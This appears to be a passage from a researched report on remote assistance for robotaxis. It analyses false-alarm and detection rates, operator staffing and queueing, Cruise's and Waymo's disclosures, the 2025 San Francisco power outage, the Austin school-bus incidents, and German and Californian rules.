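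False alarms can greatly increase the number of remote operators needed. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, estimated that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. The estimate assumes that each vehicle requests help once per 397 hours of driving, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018, and that each request takes five minutes. With 12 million vehicles on the road at an average moment, about 2,500 operators would be busy at once. If each vehicle also raised 3.6 false alarms an hour, the false alarms alone would keep 360,000 operators busy, even at 30 seconds each.

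### When many vehicles ask at once

The Erlang C formula fails when one event affects many vehicles. Fog, a software fault or a power cut that puts out the traffic lights can set off alarms across a fleet within seconds. Waymo's cars met such a power cut in San Francisco. If 43 vehicles call one operator at the same moment, the last waits 21 minutes and the average wait is more than ten. Ten operators with 430 vehicles would do no better, because all ten would be too busy to help one another.

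Goodall's example of such an event is a government lockdown that stops every automated vehicle in a city. Boston has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at any one time on average, so a lockdown there could produce more than seven times as many requests as there are operators in the whole country. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) analyses queues in which requests arrive in large batches. In its model, a backlog too large for the staff to serve at once shrinks at a constant rate, because each operator must finish one task before starting the next. To clear a burst in half the time, a company needs twice the staff, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day.

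Some services can tolerate waiting for a remote driver. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) modelled 125 remote drivers doing the work of 250 truck drivers, with average waits of up to four to ten minutes. A freight company can weigh such delays against the wages it saves, especially when its trucks have spare time between trips. Long waits are harder to accept for a robotaxi, because one that stops in a traffic lane for ten minutes blocks the vehicles behind it.

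*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested how people cope with simultaneous requests. The 23 participants, aged 18 to 28, had no experience of remote operation. Each guided simulated cars through motorway road works on a screen. One to four cars requested help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through. Participants used three methods in turn: drawing a path with the mouse, placing points for the car to follow, and choosing from paths the car proposed.

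Missed requests and waiting times rose with the number of cars, most steeply when participants had to draw the path. Workload on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. Total deviation from the middle of the lane was about four times as large with four cars as with one, so participants guided each car nearly as accurately. Extra requests seem mainly to have left vehicles waiting. Participants looked very little at the list of waiting requests, and one asked for a mode that would switch automatically to the most urgent case. With a monitor like SelfOracle, an urgent request would usually wait behind several needless ones.

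The study used a simulator without network delays, and every request in it was genuine. It does show that the time per request depends on the method, and 30 seconds is optimistic for a job like this one. When four cars asked at once, participants had up to 30 seconds per car and missed more requests than with fewer cars. Answering a yes-or-no question should take less time than providing a route through road works, but the operator also has other work to do. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) interviewed nine experts, who described what the operator and the vehicle do in a process that includes switching to remote operation and back to self-driving.

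### Requiring repeated alarms or a second monitor

A fleet can reduce false alarms by sending a request only if the alarm persists for two windows in a row. If false alarms in successive windows were independent, only 0.3% would recur in the next window. The rate would fall from 3.6 an hour to about 0.01, or one every 93 hours, which would solve the staffing problem.

But false alarms come in runs, as low p-values do in neighbouring frames. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next window, requiring two consecutive windows leaves 1.8 false alarms an hour, and each further window halves that number. To get down to one in 100 hours, the vehicle would have to wait for nine more windows after the first. That would take 27 seconds, during which it would travel about 420 metres at 35 mph. The rule can also suppress justified alarms. If the monitor had a 55% chance of detecting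 a real problem in each window, independently of the others, it would detect the problem in both of two consecutive windows only 30% of the time. The cumulative-sum test uses repeated evidence more efficiently, but it also raises false alarms when errors come in runs.

The vehicle could also ask for help only when a second monitor agrees with the first. If the second monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first's, the pair would raise one false alarm in about 28 hours and catch 44% of the scenes. If dusk disturbs both monitors, the second might confirm half of the first one's false alarms, which leaves 1.8 an hour. Asking for help when either monitor raises an alarm would catch 91% of the scenes but produce nearly 16 false alarms an hour.

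Requiring monitors to agree works best when they use different evidence, such as a novelty score and a comparison of planned paths. A slower language model could also check the alarms of a fast monitor, as in AESOP. In air-taxi scenarios, GPT-4 flagged 89% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones. If those rates held for road scenes, which nobody has shown, the check would reduce false alarms from 3.6 to 0.36 an hour. Requests from 43 vehicles would then take about 13% of one operator's time, and one in 75 would be justified. The fast monitor and the language model together would catch 49% of the scenes they are meant to detect.

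### Slowing down, asking early and cancelling

A vehicle can respond to a doubtful alarm by slowing down while it gathers more evidence. Slowing from 35 to 20 mph cuts the distance it needs to stop gently from 41 metres to 13. Driving at 20 mph for ten seconds and then speeding up again delays the car by about six seconds. That adds up to about 20 seconds an hour at 3.6 false alarms an hour, and five minutes at 50. If the car instead stopped for 30 seconds each time, it would lose almost two minutes an hour at the lower rate and 25 at the higher one. Slowing for no visible reason can also surprise the driver behind, and on a freeway this risk may outweigh the benefit.

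The vehicle can also ask early and withdraw the request if the scene clears up, as Waymo's cars can. This saves the most time when the centre is busy, because operators spend no time on a request withdrawn from the queue. When the centre is quiet, an operator opens the request at once and has spent some time on it before the vehicle cancels. A fleet could instead hold each request back for ten seconds. If half the false alarms cleared up in that time, the load on one operator with 43 vehicles would fall from 1.3 to 0.65, but every justified request would reach the operator ten seconds later.

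Daw and colleagues describe a more elaborate way of asking early, which they call look-ahead assistance. When a vehicle detects uncertainty ahead, it sends its current state to the remote centre, where a computer simulates several ways the scene could develop. A different operator chooses or draws a path for each. The vehicle receives all the paths before it gets there and can then use the one that fits what has actually happened.

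Simulating more futures covers more unlikely events, and assigning two operators to each one can expose mistakes, but both increase the number of tasks per alarm. Ten futures with two operators each make 20 tasks per alarm. If each of 43 vehicles raises 3.6 false alarms an hour, operators receive about 3,100 tasks an hour. Even at five seconds each, these would occupy more than four operators. Daw and colleagues conclude that remote centres are already much more efficient than a safety driver in every car. But their analysis assumes that requests come from disengagements, so a sensitive monitor with many false alarms could reverse the result.

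### Guaranteeing the missed-alarm rate

Engineers can set the threshold from recorded dangers instead of ordinary driving. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, require that

P(alarm, given that the scene is dangerous) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the share of dangerous scenes that the monitor may miss. Conformal p-values, described earlier for novelty monitors, limit false alarms in familiar scenes. This method uses the same ranking argument to limit missed alarms.

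The engineers collect n dangerous scenes and compute a safety score for each, with lower scores for scenes that look more dangerous. They then rank a new scene among them. Leaving ties aside, its rank is

q = (number of recorded dangerous scenes with a lower score + 1) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if q is at most 1 − ε. With 19 recorded dangers and ε set to 5%, it stays silent only if the new scene looks safer than all 19. If the new scene is dangerous and comes from the same source as the recorded ones, it has a 1 in 20 chance of looking the safest of the 20, in which case the monitor misses it.

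Luo and colleagues prove that, with n examples of dangerous scenes and a chosen tolerance ε, the monitor misses at most ε + 1/(n + 1) of dangerous scenes. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% takes at least 20 examples, and the paper recommends about 30. A conventional statistical bound with 95% confidence would need about 600. The smaller number matters because dangerous scenes are rare and expensive to collect.

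With too few examples, the method can stay within its miss-rate limit only by raising too many alarms. For warning systems that rely only on the ranking of scores, the false alarm rate provably cannot be lower than 1 − (n + 1) × ε, where n is the number of examples and ε is the miss-rate limit. With nine examples and a limit of 5%, at least half of all harmless scenes would set off the alarm. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore uses every example for calibration. Its warning system for a simulated quadcopter learned from 25 unsafe flights, so the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1 in 26, or 3.8%. Holding back ten flights for calibration, as the researchers did for a competing method, would have raised that to 1 in 11. They also found that adding recordings of safe flights reduced false alarms without weakening the guarantee.

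Luo and colleagues tested their method on two collections of recorded driving, nuScenes and one from Lyft. Trajectron++ supplied the forecasts, and a scene counted as dangerous if another road user came too close to the car. With 50 to 70 dangerous examples, the miss rate stayed within the limit and the false alarm rate on nuScenes stayed well below 1%. At 1,200 windows an hour, however, even a 0.5% rate would mean six false alarms. It is also easier to predict that a car will come close to another vehicle than that it will need help.

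The guarantee holds for any score, however poor. When the researchers replaced the score of a robot arm's grasping network with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the false alarm rate was between 90% and 95%. With the network's real score, the monitor missed 5% of failed grasps at a false alarm rate of 11%, or 10% of them at a false alarm rate of 4%. SelfOracle missed 24% of failures at its looser setting. Limiting its misses to 5% would require an even lower threshold and cause more than 50 false alarms an hour.

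The guarantee also applies to each dangerous scene separately, so misses can cluster. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who will rarely meet more than one such scene, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. In fog, a fleet could miss many dangers on one evening and none for the next month. Luo and colleagues report little variation in the miss rate across 100 random divisions of the Lyft data, and take this as evidence against such clusters. But at a limit of 6%, their variance of 0.0014 means a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the limit. They also took only one recorded path from each scene and shuffled the scenes, which removed most of the correlation that a real fleet would meet.

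The harder requirement to meet in remote help is that future dangers resemble the recorded ones. A company can easily collect scenes in which its vehicles asked for help, but it can collect far fewer in which a vehicle should have asked and did not. A 5% limit calibrated on the first kind would not apply to the second.

### What needless stops and missed scenes cost

A request is worth sending if the expected benefit of help outweighs the disturbance to the operator and the delay to the car. At a precision of 0.15%, this is true only if missing a scene is at least 650 times as bad as sending a needless request. The extra alarms at the lower threshold are worthwhile only if the ratio is at least 22,000. Either ratio may be acceptable for a flooded underpass where a passenger could drown, but neither is for a blocked lane where the car would otherwise stand still for a few minutes. A fleet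 could therefore set different thresholds for different dangers, and have its cars brake at a lower threshold than the one for calling an operator.

A needless request can also affect people outside the car if the car stops in traffic. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of harm done by stopped automated vehicles. In 2023, San Francisco's transport agency complained that robotaxis repeatedly stopped in traffic lanes and blocked buses and light rail. That year, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of the city's North Beach district and could not clear the road. In Austin in 2024, vehicles pulled over because of severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. In 2026, a vehicle there reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting.

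Tandon and colleagues drew these cases from news reports, hearings and court papers. They show that a minimal risk condition can create risks for others, but not how often this happens or how many of the stops followed a needless alarm. In the Austin storm, stopping may have been the right decision, but in the wrong place. The cases do suggest that an alarm should not automatically stop the vehicle where it is, and that operators should help a car in a traffic lane before one at the kerb. Tandon and colleagues also argue that remote assistance adds delay and coordination work for emergency crews.

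### Operators who approve by habit

An operator will most likely answer a false alarm with "carry on". After giving this answer 650 times, the operator may give it again without looking closely when a request is justified. Approving by habit is the most dangerous response in that case, because the vehicle resumes a course that its monitor flagged.

If false alarms get operators into the habit of approving requests, their wrong approvals can cancel the benefit of a more sensitive monitor. At the stricter setting, the monitor catches 55% of the scenes. If operators wrongly approve 20% of the justified requests, the fleet handles 44% of the scenes correctly. At the lower threshold the monitor catches 76%, but if the extra false alarms raised wrong approvals to 42%, the fleet would still handle only 44% correctly. The 20% and 42% figures are assumptions. The agent's wrong answer in the Austin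 school-bus case was a single mistake, which is not enough to show that habit caused it.

Research on remote operators supports the concern but does not measure it. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* lists complacency and too much trust in automation among the factors that determine how well people work with unmanned systems. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) argues that a remote operator's awareness of a scene differs significantly from that of a driver in the car. An operator who opens a request has to build that awareness from scratch, which makes it tempting to rely on the vehicle's proposal.

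In the study by Colley and colleagues, choosing from proposed paths gave participants the shortest waits and the lowest workload, 6.1 on the 20-point scale compared with 9.7 for drawing a path. But this method may also increase the temptation to accept a proposal without checking it. The vehicle drove the chosen path without checking whether it led out of the road works, and the researchers did not plant wrong proposals to measure how often people would accept them.

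A company could measure how often operators approve, out of habit, requests they should refuse by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the queue. One test an hour would take the operator about 30 seconds. The operator would then see a scene that needed attention more than once an hour instead of once every four hours. Operators must not be able to tell the tests from real requests, and no test answer may reach a moving vehicle.

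## What robotaxi companies disclose about requests for help

The false alarm estimates in the previous section rest on simulator tests because robotaxi companies do not publish how often their own vehicles raise an alarm. Cruise, which General Motors owned, came closest in November 2023, but only after the New York Times reported that workers had stepped in to assist its cars every 2.5 to five miles. Nexa (2023), an Italian internet research centre, quotes the passage on its mailing list. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people familiar with the company, and also reported that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers per vehicle.

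### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote on Hacker News that remote staff assisted the cars 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban settings. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, a spokesperson then told CNBC that a session began every four to five miles and that one assistant covered 15 to 20 vehicles. She added that the cars often opened a session before it was certain they needed help, for example when construction blocked the planned path or the software could not identify an object. Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) quotes Vogt as writing that the vehicle resolved many sessions before the human looked, that many others were requests for confirmation that took seconds, and that some took longer.

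The newspaper counted interventions by workers, while Cruise counted sessions that its cars opened. If many sessions ended before anyone looked, interventions should have been clearly rarer than sessions. But the newspaper's rate of interventions was at least as high as Cruise's rate of sessions, so its sources may have meant sessions. No regulator published a count that could show which measure the sources meant, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

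Cruise did not give the length of a session, but its other figures imply one:

average session length = share of time in a session × distance between sessions / average speed

If a car averages 12 mph including stops at lights, which is plausible for San Francisco, it covers four miles in 20 minutes and five miles in 25. The shortest average session that fits Cruise's figures is then 2% of 20 minutes, or 24 seconds, and the longest is 4% of 25 minutes, or 60 seconds. At 20 mph the range would be 14 to 36 seconds. Individual sessions could vary widely around the average. For example, if the average was 40 seconds and nine sessions in ten lasted 10 seconds, the tenth lasted more than five minutes.

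At 12 mph, each Cruise car opened 2.4 to 3 sessions an hour. That is close to the 3.6 false alarms an hour estimated earlier for a simulated novelty monitor, a rate that would overwhelm an operator with 43 vehicles. Cruise could handle its rate because each assistant had only 15 to 20 cars. Each car was in a session 2–4% of the time, so an assistant was busy for 30–80% of a shift.

### Why a withdrawn request is not simply a false alarm

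A request that the vehicle withdraws is often not a false alarm. If a lorry blocks a street with no room to pass, the car is justified in asking for help, even if the lorry drives off ten seconds later. The car may also ask about a distant object because it has time, then recognise it as a bin bag once it gets closer. The designers chose to have the car ask early and accepted that many of these requests would turn out to be unnecessary.

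A withdrawn request can also conceal an error. For example, a car might ask whether a school bus is loading, wrongly decide that it isn't, cancel the question and drive past children. The request was warranted, but a log that records every cancellation as "resolved by the vehicle" would count this as a success.

Published percentages therefore depend on what the company counts. Suppose vehicles send 100 requests and withdraw 80. Operators answer the other 20, saying "go ahead" to 15 and changing the vehicle's plan in five. If a request counts as justified only when the plan changes, precision is 5%. If every request that a human had to answer counts, precision is 20%. If the company also counts withdrawn requests that were reasonable when sent, precision could be far higher. All three figures are valid, but comparing companies that count differently would be meaningless.

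### Waymo's staffing and the missing request rate

Waymo stated in February 2026 that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, the ratio used in the staffing estimate, but not all of them are moving at once. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles each hour, so at an average of 12 mph, roughly 2,000 cars would be moving at any time, or 28 per agent.

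The same figures give an upper limit on how much help Waymo's cars could have received. Seventy agents who never paused would supply 252,000 seconds of attention an hour, or about 10.6 seconds per mile driven. Cruise's cars were in sessions 2–4% of the time, which at 12 mph is 6 to 12 seconds per mile. Waymo's agents are surely idle for part of their shifts, and if they were busy half the time, the figure would be 5.3 seconds, a little below Cruise's range. The comparison is rough because Cruise counted session time, which may include seconds before anyone looked. Still, the staffing figure alone does not establish that Waymo's cars need much less help than Cruise's did.

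Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that improvements to the ADS had "materially reduced" requests per mile, and that the vehicle resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. It gave no numbers for either claim. Since agents take only seconds to answer on average, the second claim suggests that Waymo's cars request help early and often.

Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles requested remote assistance and in what share of sessions the human's input changed the driving plan, but none gave a rate.

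| Company | What it told Markey about frequency | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It varies | Operational details are proprietary |
| May Mobility | It changes continually | Confidential, and not comparable between companies |
| Motional | Unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of interactions in 2022 to about 6% | None |
| Nuro | Nothing | Security, privacy and proprietary information |
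| Tesla | Nothing | Trade secrets |
| Waymo | Requests per mile have fallen | Trade secrets, and the raw number is not "material" |
| Zoox | Nothing | None |

Companies were more willing to disclose network delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey obtained figures from five of the seven companies, including worst-case delays of 500 milliseconds at May Mobility and 333 milliseconds at Zoox. When the human takes seconds to respond, these delays matter much less than how often vehicles request help.

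Motional's percentages are the only numbers in the letters that describe what requests are about, but they give each topic's share of interactions, not how often interactions happen. Suppose there were 100 interactions over some distance in 2022, 90 of them about static obstacles. If the number about everything else stayed at 10, there is now fewer than one about static obstacles over the same distance, and the total has fallen by 89%. But if the total stayed at 100, interactions about everything else rose from 10 to 94. Motional presents the change as progress, which is plausible, but the shares are consistent with both cases.

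The reasons for refusing have some merit. Waymo's cars ask for more context even when the software "can confidently proceed", so a high rate might reflect caution rather than weakness. May Mobility is right that companies define a session differently, as the dispute over Cruise's figure showed. Both objections apply to a bare total, but a company could also publish its definition and separate counts of the requests that vehicles withdrew, that agents confirmed, and that led to a new plan. Commercial harm is harder for an outsider to judge.

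An independent audit could test such figures without publishing them. Waymo's letter describes a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD. During a visit of several days to a remote centre, the auditors examined training and working practices and checked whether the agents' work counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving. Waymo's description doesn't mention any test of whether the vehicles request help when they should.

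### What the companies say triggers a request

Companies publicly describe the situations in which their vehicles ask for help, but not the signals that detect those situations. Aurora gives the example of an unusual road closure, and Waymo gives an odd arrangement of cones. Nuro refers to "uncertainty or unusual situations". According to Motional's *Smart Choices*, the company's robotaxis can contact an agent whenever they are uncertain how to proceed safely and legally. Readers cannot tell from these statements whether the uncertainty comes from a detector's confidence, a novelty score, a planner that finds no permitted path, or a rule an engineer wrote.

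May Mobility's letter is more specific. Its agents suggest or approve driving choices, proposed by the vehicle, that may take it outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The vehicle can recognise such a choice without estimating how unfamiliar the scene is. For example, if the only way past a parked van is across a solid line, which the car may not cross without help, its planner can detect the conflict. But if the software mistakes a flooded road for dry asphalt, the planner detects no conflict, because driving on is approved behaviour, and the car doesn't ask for help.

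Some requests to Waymo's agents don't concern driving, such as requests to check whether a car is empty or clean, so a raw total would count these together with questions about emergency scenes.

Patents describe the mechanisms in more detail. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, applied for two in 2014. *Remote assistance for an autonomous vehicle in low confidence situations* describes a vehicle that asks for help and sends sensor data when its confidence in an operation falls below a threshold. *Remote assistance for autonomous vehicles in predetermined situations* describes a vehicle that checks the scene against a list of situations in which it may ask. The first method would fail when the software is wrong but has high confidence, and the second when engineers did not anticipate the situation.

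A patent does not prove that any vehicle uses the method. The applicant must explain the invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it but need not build it, and companies also file patents to keep competitors from using an idea. These two patents are more than a decade old. Waymo now says its cars sometimes ask for help when they could confidently proceed. A low-confidence threshold alone cannot explain those requests, so at least some must have another trigger, perhaps a list of situations.

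### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that social media videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

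Waymo gave its own explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). It said its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but the car may occasionally ask an agent to confirm before it goes. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Because so many lights were out at once, confirmation requests spiked and formed a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

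The cars had the right rule for a dark signal. They requested confirmation anyway because Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to a larger fleet. A check delays a car by only a few seconds when one signal fails, but when hundreds fail, every car in the area requests confirmation at the same time, which can block a street.

The 7,000 crossings alone do not explain a backlog. If every one had produced a 30-second request, answering them would have taken about 58 hours, or 50 minutes for each of 70 agents, and Waymo describes the requests as occasional. Either the requests arrived in a short burst, or each took much longer than 30 seconds, or only some of the agents could answer them. The last is quite possible, since Waymo assigns a request only to an agent certified for that type. Waymo did not publish the number of requests,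 the longest wait or the number of cars that got stuck.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power outages, so that they can cross dark signals "more decisively". This should remove many needless requests for help, because the outage explains why a signal is dark. The cars still have to be cautious where the power is on, because a signal that looks dark there may have a broken lamp, or the camera may have failed to see a red light.

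A comment published by Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, describes a problem that faster answers would not solve. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have had to free particular cars first. A request system that treats every car separately doesn't show agents which cars those are.

### School buses in Austin

The backlog delayed answers to sensible questions. In the Austin school-bus case described in the first section, the answer was wrong. According to the NTSB, the agent answered "No" and the car passed a bus that was loading children. The request was justified, but a company that counted requests as justified only when the answer changed the car's plan might not include it.

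A slow connection seems unlikely to have given the agent outdated information, a possibility Markey's office raised. The car had stopped for the bus before it asked for help, and the stop arms were still out when it drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old would probably have shown them too. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active, and a "No" to either lets the car go. An agent who missed the lights and one who misread the type of bus would give the same answer, and the car had no way to distinguish the two mistakes. The NTSB has not said why the agent answered as they did.

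The case was one of several. The road-safety regulator NHTSA had opened an investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses on 17 October 2025, after a car without a safety driver passed a bus whose stop arm was out. The agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, since the cars were driving about two million miles a week. On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The Austin school district reported further incidents, including the one on 12 January and another two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that federal investigators are also looking into an incident on 25 March in which a Waymo car passed a bus.

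The right remedy depends on whether the car asked for help, which the public does not know for most of these incidents. If a car passed a bus without asking, its software failed to detect a situation it could not handle, and a better monitor might have helped. If it asked and received a wrong answer, a more sensitive monitor would only send more questions to the same staff. In the January case, the car would have stayed put if the company had required a second agent to confirm any answer that let it pass a possible school bus.

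The evidence in Austin came from outside the company, from school bus cameras that film every vehicle passing an extended stop arm. They record a vehicle whether or not its software detected anything, so they can reveal cases missing from a log of help requests.

### Legal duties to recognise limits

Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to be able to recognise its own system limits. The vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it reaches one of those limits or the edge of its approved operating area, or when it could continue only by breaking traffic law. In the last case, it must also propose possible manoeuvres to a human, whom the Act calls the technical supervisor, and supply the data that person needs to decide. This would apply, for example, if a van blocked the lane and the vehicle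 could pass only by crossing a solid line.

The Act treats a vehicle's limits as something the vehicle can detect, but the tests in earlier sections show that this is only partly true. A planner can register that every available path breaks a rule, but a network that confidently overlooks a child gives no sign that it has reached a limit. This section of the Act sets no detection rate or maximum false alarm rate, so what counts as recognising a limit well enough has to be decided during approval. Another section requires vehicle owners to store the number and times of approved manoeuvres and give them to the federal motor authority on request, so a German regulator can obtain part of the count that Markey could not.

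California's requirements are less direct. Its deployment rules require a manufacturer to describe how its vehicle reacts when it leaves its operational design domain, for example by moving out of traffic and stopping. The training rule that Zoox's letter cites, section 227.38(f) of the motor vehicle department's regulations, covers remote staff. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue notices to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. It also requires a voice link that lets emergency crews reach a remote human, and requires companies to direct their vehicles away from an area when officials close it by electronic message.

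The last two provisions cover vehicles that have not recognised an emergency themselves. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) cited the scene of a shooting in Austin as a sign that remote supervision has limits when the public needs urgent intervention. Waymo's agents respond to requests from the vehicle, so if the car has not detected an ambulance it is blocking, the paramedic has to contact the agents another way.

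The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Zoox operates under a federal exemption that permits its remote guidance and requires training and reporting, but the exemption applies only to Zoox. In a press release of 31 March 2026, Markey's office announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing a bill that would set standards for staff location, delay and qualifications, and require reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

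### Measures that no company publishes

Regulators already collect detailed figures about robotaxis. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report any physical contact with another vehicle, a person or property, and *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (Infobae, 2026) counts 797 such reports for Waymo in six months. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes while waiting for a remote human's answer may not appear in these federal records if it touches nothing.

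Requests per mile would be the easiest measure to add. Waymo already tracks its requests by city and time of day, and May Mobility keeps its sessions in a searchable database. Mileage data are less certain to be available. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* notes that Waymo discloses its driverless mileage voluntarily and that other companies need not disclose theirs. Press figures are not a reliable substitute. Infobae puts Waymo's mileage at about two million miles a week, half of what the company stated in February.

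The false alarm rate takes more work to measure, because someone has to review a random sample of requests and judge whether each was reasonable when the vehicle sent it. Companies have the recordings to do this. Tesla already audits selected sessions every week, but it checks its operators' decisions, not whether the car should have asked for help.

The detection rate is the most important for safety and the hardest to measure, because request logs omit scenes in which the vehicle should have asked for help but didn't. Companies would have to look for those scenes in collision records, passengers' calls, police complaints, footage from outside cameras and random samples of ordinary driving. If one scene in 100 hours needed help, as the staffing estimate assumed, reviewers would have to watch about 3,000 hours of driving to find 30. A fleet the size of Waymo's drives that much in less than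 two hours.

A law that required companies to disclose only the number of help requests per mile could make matters worse, because a company can halve that number by raising its thresholds for asking. Its vehicles would then look more capable while missing more of the scenes in which they needed a human.
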